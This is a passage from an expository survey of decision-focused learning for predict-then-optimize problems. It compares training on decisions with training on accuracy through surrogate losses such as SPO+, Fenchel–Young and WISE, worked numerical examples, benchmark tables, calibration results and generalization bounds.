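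Farhat offers the link between accuracy and robustness as a hypothesis, and the evidence is limited. Prediction error is in different units across the three problems, which also differ in many other ways, so accuracy may not explain why the knapsack was more fragile. The shifts designed to increase regret also relied on each method's own approximate gradient, so a method with a poor gradient may have looked robust because it produced a weak attack.

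Lee and colleagues later tested transfer more directly by changing the constraints after training. They trained linear models on routes from the top left to the bottom right of a grid, then tested them on routes from the bottom left to the top right. They also trained on a knapsack that could hold 50% of the items' total weight, then changed its capacity. The table gives normalized regret in percent for the most nonlinear data, where a linear model fits worst. SPO+ is Elmachtoub and Grigas's surrogate loss, and LAVA is a method that compares the best decision with neighbouring corners.

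| Training method | Original routes | New routes | Knapsack at 50% | At 30% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.4 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| LAVA | 6.2 | 123.4 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| PEAR | 4.2 | 21.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

On the original routes, the decision-trained models in the table had less than half the regret of the model trained on squared error, but on the new routes they all did worse than that model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the other decision-focused methods memorize good paths, whereas squared error gives every road equal weight. In a third test, the researchers trained models to choose portfolios without short positions (bets that a price will fall) and then allowed such positions. PEAR had the lowest regret under the original rule, but the model trained on squared error did best once short positions were allowed.

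The knapsack results are more favourable to training on decisions. PEAR had the lowest regret at every capacity, even though its squared error was about a third higher than that of the model trained for accuracy. So inaccurate predictions can transfer well if they still rank the options correctly for the new problem. SPO+ also kept its advantage at 30% capacity but lost it at 90%. This may be because the knapsack excludes only the worst items at 90%, and their order hardly affected regret at 50%.

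### Why a limited model needs the freedom

The freedom also supports Wilder and colleagues' defence of training on decisions, because a limited model can make its unavoidable errors where they do little harm. A straight line, with only two adjustable numbers, cannot match costs of 0, 0, 0 and 4. But to choose correctly when the alternative costs 1, a rising line only has to cross 1 somewhere between x = 2 and x = 3. The least-squares line, which minimizes the average squared error, crosses 1 too early, at x = 1.5. In a similar example from Liu, a driver following a least-squares fit would switch routes at x = 4 instead of near x = 1.

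This defence is weaker when the model already fits well. On Lee and colleagues' most nearly linear route data, training on decisions with SPO+ instead of squared error reduced normalized regret on the original routes only from 0.14% to 0.12%. On the new routes, regret rose to 9.4% with SPO+ but stayed at 0.14% with squared error.

### Adding accuracy back

The standard compromise is a mixed loss, which adds squared error to the decision loss with a weight α:

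mixed loss = decision loss + α × squared error

In the route example, the line x − 1.1 has zero regret when the alternative costs 1. Its squared error is 1.61, compared with 6 for 2x − 4, so most of the error of 2x − 4 was unnecessary. However, any line with zero regret has a squared error above 1.5, while the least-squares line has 1.2. Minimising the mixed loss leads to a line just below x − 1 if α is less than about 0.83, and to the least-squares line, which has a regret of 0.25, if α is greater.

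Tang and Khalil (2022) tested mixed losses on route, knapsack and travelling-salesperson problems in *PyEPO*, a software library for decision-focused learning. They found that models trained with SPO+ and one other surrogate had high prediction errors mainly because the scale of the predictions had shifted, which is harmless with a linear objective. As they increased the weight on accuracy, the squared error fell to about the level of ordinary linear regression while regret barely changed, so an accuracy term can correct the scale without making decisions much worse.

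Better accuracy doesn't guarantee transfer, though. The line x − 1.1 predicts a cost of 1.9 at x = 3, so if the alternative's cost rises to 2.5, the driver again takes the route that costs 4. The average regret is 0.375, the same as for the much less accurate 2x − 4.

Choosing α is also difficult. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared the gradients of the two losses in a budget-allocation problem. The gradients often pointed in conflicting directions, and the accuracy gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times as long as the decision gradient, so it could outweigh the decision gradient in a simple weighted sum. Their method scales both gradients to the same length before combining them. In one version, the accuracy gradient's influence fades during training. It guides the model early on, when the decision gradient is weak and noisy,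 but by the end it does little to keep the predictions accurate. A mixed loss with a fixed weight penalizes inaccurate predictions throughout training.

In *TaskMet*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn that a mixed loss can also overfit one task. They instead train the model only on prediction error, but learn which errors should count most. An inner loop fits the model by minimizing a weighted squared error, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to improve the decisions. As long as every kind of error has positive weight, only a perfect prediction has zero loss, so a sufficiently flexible model is still trained toward the true values. In the route example, counting the case x = 2 four times gives roughly the line 0.95x − 1.05, which has zero regret with the alternative at 1. But this line also fails with the alternative at 2.5, because a straight line still can't fit every case, however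 the errors are weighted.

Decision-focused fine-tuning starts from an accurate model and limits how far training on decisions can move its predictions. In *DFF*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) multiply each prediction by a learned factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and prove that this raises the root mean squared error by at most ε times the root-mean-square size of the original predictions. For predictions of about 30 minutes and ε = 0.2, the error can rise by at most about 6 minutes. Training changes only the factors, so the original model can be of any type.

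Yang and colleagues tested the method on data from the ride-hailing company DiDi, which divides a subsidy budget among 105 cities according to how well subsidies are predicted to work in each.

| Model | Normalized regret | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, trained for accuracy | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network, trained with SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
| Boosted trees with fine-tuning | 2.39% | 0.49 |

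The fine-tuned model made decisions as good as the neural network's, with about a quarter of the neural network's squared error. The true subsidy effects clustered around two values, as did the fine-tuned predictions, while the neural network's predictions had a single peak. In a second test, fine-tuning a simulation of the market reduced regret from 2.79% to 2.11% and left squared error almost unchanged. Regret levelled off once ε exceeded 0.2, while squared error kept rising, so a small correction achieved most of the gain.

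The limit also makes the result depend on the quality of the original model. In one portfolio test, fine-tuned trees had a regret of 15.97%, only slightly lower than the original trees' 16.08% and higher than the 14.46% of a neural network trained purely for accuracy. All these comparisons measure regret on the task that the correction was trained for, so they don't test transfer to other tasks.

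Training on several tasks addresses transfer more directly. *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize* (2022) combines the decision errors of several optimization problems in one loss. This performed better in its experiments than training separately for each task, especially with little data and many tasks. In the route example, training with the alternative's cost at both 1 and 2.5 would rule out 2x − 4. An accuracy term would then favour a line such as 1.6x − 2.25 over 5x − 10, since it has zero regret at both costs and a squared error of about 2.1 instead of 31.5. But it predicts only 2.55 at x = 3, so if the alternative's cost rose to 3, the driver would again take the route that costs 4.

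## Gradients through a solver and the errors they introduce

Researchers have several ways to replace the missing gradient of regret, and each introduces errors that a model can exploit.

### Why regret gives no gradient

By the chain rule, the effect of a weight on regret is the product of three factors: how the prediction changes with the weight, how the decision changes with the prediction, and how the true cost changes with the decision. Mandi and colleagues explain that the second factor is the problem. In a linear problem, the decision stays the same while the predicted costs remain inside one normal cone and jumps at the boundaries between cones, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

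In the earlier two-item example, with values written as negative costs, suppose the true costs are c = (−2.5, −3) and the predicted costs are ĉ = (−2.8, −2.7). The solver picks the first item, for a regret of 0.5. Changing either prediction by 0.01 doesn't change the choice, so the gradient of the regret is (0, 0), even though raising the first item's predicted cost by slightly more than 0.1 would remove all the regret.

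More data doesn't remove the flat regions. Regret averaged over a thousand cases has many small steps, so it looks like a slope, but it is still flat almost everywhere. Gupta and Huang (2024) point out in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* that the expected regret can have a useful gradient, but that averaging the gradients of individual cases doesn't estimate it.

Some methods don't use gradients. A decision tree can be trained by choosing splits according to regret, and for a linear model, an integer program can find the weights with the lowest training regret. These methods optimize regret itself, but they work only for certain models or problems and can be slow. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that two-class classification is a special case of minimizing regret, and minimizing the number of classification errors is already NP-hard in many cases.

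### Smoothing the problem

If the objective has curvature, the best decision usually moves gradually as the predicted costs change. That decision satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations that balance the slope of the objective against the binding constraints. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system whose solution is the derivative of the decision with respect to the predicted costs. Amos and Kolter's OptNet (2017) does this for quadratic problems, and later software extends it to most convex ones.

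The derivative is exact, but a linear problem first needs added curvature, such as the quadratic penalty in the earlier route example. With the same penalty on shares of the two items and a weight of μ = 1, the solver takes 55% of the first item and 45% of the second. The smoothed regret is 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, and its gradient with respect to the predicted costs is (−0.25, 0.25). A training step therefore correctly raises the first item's predicted cost and lowers the second's.

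The smoothed loss can fall without any change in the real decision. If the predictions move to (−2.76, −2.74), the first item's share falls to 51% and the smoothed regret to 0.255. But the real solver can't take 51% of an item, so it still takes the first one, and the regret is still 0.5. Once the order is right, the smoothed loss keeps falling until the second item's predicted lead reaches 1, although any lead gives the right decision. A model with limited capacity may widen that lead at the expense of decisions in other cases. A smaller μ reduces the distortion, but when μ is 0.1 or less, the gradient is zero again.

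Other methods add an entropy term or a logarithmic barrier. Mandi and Guns (2020) use an interior-point solver, which approaches the optimal corner from inside the feasible set. They stop it early and differentiate the smoother problem it has solved by then.

### Training through a relaxed solver

Many combinatorial problems are slow to solve, and training needs thousands of solutions. A common shortcut is to drop the requirement that decisions be whole numbers, which leaves a much easier linear problem. The model then learns from a solver that can return fractional decisions, which the original problem doesn't allow.

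Suppose a knapsack has a capacity of 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 9, and items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 6. The best whole-item choice is B and C, worth 12. The relaxed solver fills the knapsack in order of value per unit of weight, so it takes A and four-fifths of B or C, worth 13.8. If the model overestimates A's value at 18, the relaxed solver still makes the same choice, so its regret is zero and training on that regret does not correct the error. The exact solver, however, now takes A because 18 is more than the 12 for B and C, and loses 3 compared with the best whole-item choice.

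The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Ferber and colleagues (2020) trained through a tighter relaxation. They added constraints that cut off fractional solutions until the linear problem had the same answer as the original. According to Mandi and colleagues, this improved regret over simply dropping the whole-number requirement, which suggests that the plain relaxation had made the results worse. Generating the extra constraints is slow, and training has to repeat it for every case on every pass. Mandi, Demirović and colleagues (2020) trained with the SPO+ loss on both relaxed and exact problems and found no significant difference in the final regret. Mandi and colleagues warn against generalizing from that result, because it may depend on how far the relaxed optimum lies from the exact one.

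### Perturbing the costs

Another group of methods leaves the solver alone and changes its input. Black-box differentiation, which Pogančić and colleagues introduced, calls the solver once on the predicted costs and once after adding a multiple δ of the true costs. It uses the difference between the two decisions as the gradient:

w*(ĉ + δc) − w*(ĉ)

In the example, δ = 1 gives perturbed costs of (−5.3, −5.7), so the second call returns the second item. The estimate is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), which again points the right way. If δ is less than 0.2, both calls return the first item and the estimate is zero.

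Gupta and Huang work out which loss this procedure minimizes. Let V(ĉ) be the lowest predicted cost of any decision. If ĉ moves a little in the direction of the true costs c, V changes at the rate c·w*(ĉ), which is the true cost of the chosen decision. Black-box differentiation replaces that rate with a forward difference:

[V(ĉ + δc) − V(ĉ)] / δ

Because V is concave, a forward difference can underestimate the true cost but never overestimate it. In the example, with δ = 1, it gives −5.7 + 2.8 = −2.9, while the chosen item's true cost is −2.5. Training can therefore settle on predictions whose cost the loss understates. In one of Gupta and Huang's examples, the forward difference favored a policy with significant regret.

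Gupta and Huang propose a backward difference, [V(ĉ) − V(ĉ − hc)] / h, which can only overestimate the true cost. In their example, both this and a central difference, which averages the forward and backward differences, led to an essentially optimal policy. But the backward difference has flat regions. In the two-item example it equals −2.5 with a gradient of zero for any h, because subtracting the true costs makes the first item look even better relative to the second. Gupta and Huang start training from the SPO+ solution instead of from scratch.

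Perturbed optimizers, from Berthet and colleagues (2020), add random noise to the predicted costs many times, solve the problem each time and average the decisions. If each item's cost gets independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the solver takes the first item in about 53% of draws. The expected regret under noise is then about 0.26, and its gradient is about (−0.14, 0.14). This loss allows the same kind of false progress as the quadratic term, because the final solver runs without noise. Less noise brings the loss closer to true regret but makes the gradient estimates vary more from sample to sample.

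### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas derive SPO+ by replacing regret with something larger that is easier to minimize. Every decision the solver might return has the same predicted cost, V(ĉ). So subtracting αĉ·w and adding αV(ĉ) leaves regret unchanged for any number α:

regret = max (c − αĉ)·w + αV(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

Here w ranges over the decisions that are optimal under ĉ, and the maximum breaks ties in the worst way. Letting w range over all of S instead can only raise the maximum. The result equals regret in the limit of large α, but Elmachtoub and Grigas fix α at 2. Finally, they replace V(ĉ) with ĉ·w*(c), the predicted cost of the truly best decision, which is at least as large. This gives

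SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c)

The loss is never below regret, and it is convex in the prediction, so a linear model has no local minima to get stuck in. It has kinks, where a subgradient serves in place of a gradient. One subgradient is

2(w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c))

and it takes only one solver call beyond the known best decision.

In the two-item example, c − 2ĉ = (3.1, 2.4), so the maximum is 3.1 and the loss is 3.1 + 2 × (−2.7) + 3 = 0.7. Without the last replacement, the loss would be 3.1 − 5.6 + 3 = 0.5, which is the true regret, so that replacement adds the entire excess of 0.2. Since 2ĉ − c = (−3.1, −2.4), the first item has the lower value, and the subgradient is 2((0, 1) − (1, 0)) = (−2, 2).

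A step of 0.05 against this subgradient moves the predictions to (−2.7, −2.8). The solver now takes the right item, but the SPO+ loss is still 0.3. If g is the second item's predicted lead over the first, SPO+ in this example is max(0, 0.5 − 2g), which is zero only once g reaches 0.25, half the true lead. The hinge loss used in support vector machines has the same shape, and Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ equals the hinge loss in the two-class case.

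Convexity makes the SPO+ loss unbounded. If the model put the first item ahead by 5, SPO+ would be 10.5, although the regret would still be 0.5. Training a limited model on this loss may therefore cause several new wrong decisions in order to make one wildly wrong prediction less wrong.

### Losses built from the best decision

The Fenchel–Young loss trains the model to reproduce the best decision. Its gradient is w*(c) minus the average decision under noise. With the same noise as before, that is (0, 1) − (0.53, 0.47) = (−0.53, 0.53). The true costs enter only through w*(c), so the gradient doesn't depend on how much worse the wrong decision is. It would be the same if the second item were worth 300 instead of 3.

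Mulamba and colleagues (2021) compare the best decision with a stored list of other feasible decisions, which avoids most of the solver calls. Mandi and colleagues report that solving only 5% of the training cases is often enough. One version of the loss is the predicted cost of the best decision minus the lowest predicted cost on the list. In the example this is −2.7 + 2.8 = 0.1. Dividing every prediction by ten reduces the loss to 0.01 without changing any decision, and predicting zero for everything reduces it to zero. Mulamba and colleagues prevented this by replacing ĉ with ĉ − c, which gives a prediction of zero a loss of 0.5. The loss still can't penalize a bad decision that isn't on the list.

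LAVA, whose transfer results appeared earlier, chooses the comparisons more systematically. Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, use the fact that a corner is optimal exactly when no neighbouring corner is cheaper. They find the neighbours of each best decision before training, and then minimize the sum over those neighbours of

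max(ĉ·w*(c) − ĉ·w_neighbour, −ε)

With the margin ε set at 0.1, shrinking all predictions to zero no longer minimizes the loss. Training needs no solver and no record of the true costs, only the best decisions, so the size of the true loss plays no part, as with the Fenchel–Young loss. Finding all of a corner's neighbours can also take too long when the corner is degenerate, meaning that more constraints meet there than are needed to define it.

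### Learned losses and cost directions

Shah and colleagues (2022) fit a loss function for each training case, using a method called locally optimized decision losses (LODL). LODL samples predictions around the true costs, calculates the regret of each one with the solver, and fits a simple convex function to the results. The predictive model then trains on that function, so the solver runs only beforehand. However, the fitted function is itself a learned model and can be wrong wherever the samples were sparse. A 2024 follow-up, efficient global losses (EGL), needs fewer samples and aims to keep the fitted loss accurate for predictions further from the true costs.

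Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, avoid the solver entirely. Regret ignores the scale of the predicted costs but is proportional to the scale of the true ones. Their WISE loss therefore measures the squared error in the direction of the cost vector and multiplies it by the vector's length:

WISE(ĉ, c) = ‖c‖ · ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖²

The formula doesn't involve the feasible set, so its value doesn't depend on whether an error changes the decision. It can also give more weight to days when a wrong choice matters less. A day on which two routes take 100 and 101 minutes gets more than six times the weight of a day on which they take 10 and 20, though a wrong choice adds only 1 minute on the first day and 10 on the second.

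### When minimizing the surrogate minimizes regret

A surrogate loss is calibrated, or Fisher consistent, if the prediction with the lowest average surrogate loss also has the lowest average regret. Suppose route A is 1 minute faster than route B on six days out of ten and 4 minutes slower on the other four, and the features don't distinguish the days. On average A is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 minute slower, so the driver should always take B. The table shows what an unrestricted model would predict after minimizing each loss.

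| Loss | Predicted time of A minus B | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | B |
| Regret with a quadratic term, μ = 1 | 1 or more | B |
| WISE | positive | B |
| SPO+ | −0.5 | A |
| Fenchel–Young, noise of 1 minute per route | −0.36 | A |
| LAVA, ε = 0.1 | −0.1 | A |

Fenchel–Young, LAVA and SPO+ choose the route that is faster on more days. Fenchel–Young and LAVA do so because they ignore the size of the true loss. SPO+ uses the true costs, but between two options its subgradient has a fixed size whenever it isn't zero, so a day when A is 4 minutes slower affects the update no more than a day when A is 1 minute faster. WISE chooses correctly because its minimizer is the average cost vector divided by a constant. Wan and Liu prove that WISE is calibrated in general.

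SPO+ is calibrated under conditions that this example violates. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the model can represent any function, that the costs given x have a positive density everywhere and are symmetric about their average, and that the average costs have a single best decision. The main step of the proof uses the average subgradient, which is 2(E[w*(c)] − E[w*(2ĉ − c)]). If ĉ is the average of c, then 2ĉ − c is the mirror image of c and, by symmetry, has the same distribution, so the two terms cancel and the loss is at its minimum.

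Neither symmetry nor a continuous distribution is enough on its own to make SPO+ calibrated. In one counterexample, the costs are continuous but skewed, with a mean of (2, 2). SPO+ is minimized there by predicting (0, 0), which makes all decisions tie. Squared error is calibrated without the symmetry condition, so calibration gives no reason to prefer SPO+. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge this and base their case for SPO+ on experiments.

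These guarantees also assume a correctly specified model, but the main reason to train on decisions is that the model is misspecified. Gupta and Huang tested a misspecified model on a single yes-or-no decision. The average cost of acting falls in a straight line from 2 at x = 0 to −0.2 at x = 0.55, then stays at −0.2 up to x = 2. The right policy is to act when x exceeds 0.5, and a straight line that crosses zero there can represent it. The least-squares line crosses zero near x = 1.14, so it gives the wrong decision in about a third of cases.

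With skewed noise, the regret of SPO+, Fenchel–Young and black-box differentiation stayed above the best achievable, however much data they had. SPO+ got worse as the noise became more skewed, but misspecification hurt it significantly even when the noise was symmetric. Gupta and Huang argue that the reasoning behind many surrogates assumes predictions close to the realized costs, which a misspecified model can't produce. Only their backward and central differences approached the best line. They prove that minimizing the backward version leads to the best policy in the model family as data accumulate, if h shrinks at a suitable rate and the predictions are spread smoothly enough. But their loss isn't convex, so training may not find that minimum.

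### When predictions outgrow the perturbation

*Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (Spitzer and Sanson, 2026) traces another weakness of perturbation methods to the scale of the predictions. Regret doesn't constrain that scale, so it can drift during training, but researchers usually fix the size of the perturbation beforehand.

Scaling up a prediction increases its stability radius, the distance to the nearest cone boundary, by the same factor. In the two-item example, black-box differentiation with δ = 1 gives a useful gradient at first. If all the predictions grow by the same factor of more than five, the first item's false lead exceeds 0.5, so the perturbation no longer changes the choice and the gradient is zero, even though the regret is still 0.5.

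Training itself can cause this growth. Suppose the model already ranks two items correctly, with a lead of 0.1. Under the random noise described earlier, the solver still picks the wrong item 47% of the time. Raising the lead to 1 cuts that to 24%, so the loss falls even though the ranking was already correct. The gradient can then vanish for cases the model still gets wrong.

Spitzer and Sanson work out the two extremes for each method. The table leaves out constant factors.

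| Method | Predictions much larger than the perturbation | Predictions much smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box differentiation | zero | w*(c) − w*(ĉ) |
| Perturbed optimizers | zero | depends only on the noise and the true costs |
| SPO+ | w*(c) − w*(ĉ) | w*(c) − w*(−c) |

The expression w*(c) − w*(ĉ) is the Fenchel–Young gradient without the noise. A method whose gradient reduces to this expression imitates known solutions instead of reducing regret, and it no longer distinguishes mistakes that add a lot of regret from those that add little. When predictions are small, the gradients of perturbed optimizers and SPO+ contain no information about the current prediction. Spitzer and Sanson conclude that such a gradient can't indicate how to improve the prediction. That is too strong for SPO+, where the "perturbation" is the true cost vector. The SPO+ gradient remains a subgradient of a convex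 loss at every scale of the prediction, so a small enough step still brings the prediction closer to the minimum.

Their remedy is to rescale the predicted costs before perturbing them. One version divides the vector by its length, and the other divides it by 1 + ‖ĉ‖/κ, which keeps the length below κ and barely changes short vectors. Neither changes the exact solver's decision. Both limit how large the stability radius can be, but it can still be arbitrarily small, because two large costs can be almost equal and a tiny change then reverses their order. Others had already normalized costs for particular methods, and Minervini and colleagues (2023) instead adjust δ to the length of the prediction during training.

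To show the failure, Spitzer and Sanson built a toy problem in which the solver maximizes an objective over three possible decisions, the corners A, B and C of a triangle. A is always best. C lies in nearly the opposite direction from the true objective and is 10 or 100 times as far from the origin as B, so choosing it gives a very poor result. Each case rotates the triangle and the objective by a random angle, and a neural network has to predict the objective from that angle. They used 100 cases each for training, evaluation and testing, and trained each method ten times.

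With perturbed optimizers alone, the share of training cases that ended at C didn't reliably fall to zero. Even in runs where it did, some evaluation cases stayed at C. The problem was worse when C was 100 times as far out. With the cap on length, the share at C fell to zero in both training and evaluation, and regret was lower in both versions of the problem. The uncapped model's evaluation loss didn't rise as it does in ordinary overfitting, and Spitzer and Sanson conclude that the model never learned from certain cases. This fits a prediction so deep in C's region that noise can't reach A or B. Their plots show the share of cases at C and the loss, but not the length of the predicted vectors, so the drift is an inference.

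They also ran two standard benchmarks, each in three versions. Each cell lists the percentage regret without rescaling, with division by length, and with the cap.

| Problem | SPO+ | Black-box differentiation | Perturbed optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path 1 | 21.24 / 15.40 / 15.40 | 16.55 / 17.92 / 16.41 | 17.73 / 16.08 / 16.30 |
| Shortest path 2 | 10.07 / 10.12 / 10.40 | 11.92 / 11.32 / 10.83 | 11.83 / 10.55 / 11.18 |
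| Shortest path 3 | 8.43 / 7.67 / 8.50 | 10.15 / 9.63 / 11.29 | 125.57 / 13.10 / 15.72 |
| Matching 1 | 91.72 / 90.38 / 90.09 | 91.53 / 91.16 / 90.62 | 92.08 / 92.27 / 92.03 |
| Matching 2 | 91.90 / 89.31 / 89.66 | 91.19 / 90.90 / 90.17 | 92.35 / 92.66 / 92.33 |
| Matching 3 | 88.02 / 88.79 / 88.14 | 90.19 / 91.13 / 88.97 | 92.35 / 92.33 / 92.05 |

Regret fell most for perturbed optimizers on the third shortest-path problem, from 125.57% to 13.10% or 15.72%. Most other changes are small. Dividing by length made regret worse in 6 of the 18 comparisons and the cap made it worse in 4, although Spitzer and Sanson describe the cap as a consistent improvement. They also tuned the cap's extra setting, κ, over three values, which gave the cap more chances of a good result. They acknowledge that the benchmark gains don't prove that better stability caused the improvement, so they built the toy problem.

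## When training on decisions beats training on accuracy

Low regret on past cases doesn't guarantee low regret on new ones. A generalization bound limits how much worse a trained model can do on new cases, but it doesn't show whether decision-focused learning or two-stage training will produce the better model. Finding out requires comparing the two directly, and the result depends mainly on how well the model family can describe the data.

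### From past cases to new ones

El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, proved a bound for linear objectives with known linear constraints. They assume that past and new cases come independently from the same process. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family then satisfies

average regret on new cases ≤ average regret on past cases + 2ω√(2D·log(nK²)/n) + ω√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

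n is the number of past cases, K is the number of corners of the feasible set, and ω is the largest possible difference in true cost between the worst and best decisions. D is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how freely the family's decisions can vary from case to case. For linear models, D is at most the number of features times the number of predicted costs.

Both added terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes about four times as much data. The number of corners often grows exponentially with problem size, but it affects the bound only through its logarithm. Even so, the bound can be very loose. The 5-by-5 grid from the earlier route benchmark has 40 roads and 70 routes, so with five features D is at most 200. Regret can never exceed ω, but the term containing D stays above ω until there are about 30,000 past cases, so the bound is uninformative before then.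 With a million cases, the term is still 0.19ω.

The bound on regret for new cases covers every model in the family, so it applies however the model was trained. If decision-focused learning finds the lowest regret on past cases, it also gets the smallest bound on new ones. But a smaller bound doesn't mean lower regret. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that such bounds are too loose to show whether training on decisions or training on accuracy is better.

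In practice, most training minimizes a surrogate loss, which adds another step to the guarantee. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, show that with linear constraints, bringing regret within ε of its minimum requires bringing the SPO+ loss within about ε² of its own. Their assumptions include symmetric costs and an unrestricted model, which SPO+ needs in order to be calibrated. The loss approaches its minimum at a rate of about 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so the bound on excess regret shrinks only at a rate of about n^(−1/4). Halving that bound takes 16 times as much data. *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (2024) derives the same rate for time series, in which each case depends on earlier ones.

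If the feasible set has a suitably curved boundary instead of flat faces, an SPO+ loss within about ε of its minimum is enough, and the guarantee improves to about 1/√n. These rates are upper bounds on the error, so SPO+ may learn faster on a typical problem.

### Why two-stage training can learn faster

The comparisons below measure regret against the best decision possible given the features, so a perfect model has zero regret even when the costs are partly random.

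*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares least-squares prediction with training that minimizes regret exactly, assuming linear costs and a model family that contains the true average costs. Without further assumptions, both methods have regret of order 1/√n. That rate allows for problems in which the best and second-best decisions almost tie in a large share of cases, but such near-ties are usually rarer in any one problem.

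Hu and colleagues use a number α to describe how rare near-ties are. The probability that the two best decisions differ in average cost by less than g, without tying exactly, is at most a constant times g^α. A larger α means fewer near-ties. If the differences spread smoothly over a range that starts at zero, α is 1.

| α | Two-stage regret | Decision-focused regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
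| 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) |
| 2 | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) |
| General formula | n^(−(1+α)/2) | n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) |

Two-stage predictions have errors of about 1/√n, which can change the decision only where the best options differ by about that much or less. The share of such cases is about n^(−α/2), and each wrong decision makes the outcome worse by about 1/√n. Multiplying the two gives the two-stage rate of n^(−(1+α)/2). This argument needs the error to be small at almost every value of the features, so Hu and colleagues assume that as well.

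One example of the difference uses a decision w between −1 and 1 that costs c·w. A single feature x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the average of c for a given x is x. The best decision is therefore −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. The model predicts c as x − θ, where the correct θ is 0. If training gives some other θ, the decision is wrong for x between 0 and θ, and the average regret is θ²/2.

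Least squares estimates θ by averaging x − c over the n past cases. If the noise in c has variance σ², the expected regret is σ²/(2n). Training on regret uses the costs only to choose the value of x at which the decision switches. Any two values of θ between the same two neighbouring observations of x lead to the same decisions, so they have the same training regret. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 cases, regret fell in proportion to n^(−1.02) with least squares and n^(−0.669) with training on regret. At those rates, eight times as much data cuts regret to about an eighth with the first method and a quarter with the second.

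Hu and colleagues also prove that the slower rate is essentially the best possible when the only assumption is that the family contains the best decision rule. Two-stage training achieves a faster rate under the stronger assumption that the family contains the true average costs. If that assumption fails, minimizing regret still leads to the best decision rule in the family as data accumulate, whereas two-stage training may lead to a worse one.

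They tested both situations on the 5-by-5 grid, with 50 to 1,000 past cases and average costs that followed a fifth-degree polynomial in five features. Minimizing regret exactly was too difficult, so they used SPO+ instead. Two-stage training had lower regret when the model included the right polynomial terms, but SPO+ had lower regret when both methods were limited to a linear model. With a flexible kernel model, two-stage regret approached zero and was only slightly higher than with the correct polynomial, while SPO+ did worse. That may be partly because SPO+ is hard to optimize, since they had to train it approximately when there were more than 500 cases.

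A more flexible predictor can sometimes be an alternative to training on decisions. Wilder and colleagues' random forest did as well as the decision-trained network on advertising, but not on matching. Hu and colleagues add that a linear model can have high regret even when trained with SPO+. They see a stronger argument for training on decisions when people need to understand how a model reaches its predictions, since a simple model may then still be worth using.

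### Stocking two products

When costs are nonlinear, the average of an unknown quantity may not be enough to make a good decision. A shop that loses more from running out than from overstocking needs to know how likely high demand is, so its model has to predict a distribution. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize Versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization*, compare three ways of using the data:

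- Two-stage training uses maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution under which the past data are most probable.
- Decision-focused learning picks the distribution whose recommended decision would have cost least on the past data.
- Sample average approximation has no model and directly picks the decision that would have cost least.

A smaller version of one of their experiments shows how these methods differ. A shop stocks two products. Each unsold unit costs $1 and each unit of unmet demand costs $5. Daily demand for each product follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 3 for the first and 6 for the second. The best order for each product is 0.97 units above its average demand, which is enough to cover demand on five days out of six. The shop knows that the second product sells twice as much as the first on average, so its model has a single unknown,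 θ, and predicts average demands of θ and 2θ.

If the model also has the right standard deviation, the expected regret with n days of data is about $0.75/n for two-stage training, $1.67/n for decision-focused learning and $3.33/n for sample average approximation. Two-stage training does best because it uses the exact demand on each day. The cost of a slightly larger order depends only on whether demand exceeded the order, so decision-focused learning makes little use of how far demand was above or below the order. Sample average approximation has the same weakness and also ignores the link between the two products.

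Elmachtoub and colleagues prove this ordering for smooth expected costs and a correct model family, in the limit of large samples. It applies to the whole distribution of regret, so two-stage training is the least likely to produce regret above any given threshold. Near the best decision, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the model's parameters. In large samples, maximum likelihood reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the theoretical minimum for the variance of that error. The result also holds with constraints and when decisions depend on features. When they depend on features, the comparison leaves out sample average approximation, because it could fit a separate decision to every past case and give no guidance on new ones.

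Now suppose the model wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 1.1. Two-stage training still estimates the average demands correctly, but it orders about 0.10 too much of each product, however much data it has. Decision-focused learning compensates by lowering θ by about 0.06. Adjusting θ alone can't correct both orders, so the first is still about 0.04 too high and the second is about 0.02 too low. The lasting regret is about 1.4 cents a day for two-stage training and 0.14 cents for decision-focused learning. Sample average approximation has no lasting regret.

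The table adds the regret from limited data, using the large-sample formulas. All figures are expected regret in cents per day, and the lowest possible expected cost is about $3.00 a day.

| Days of data | Two-stage | Decision-focused | Sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 16.7 |
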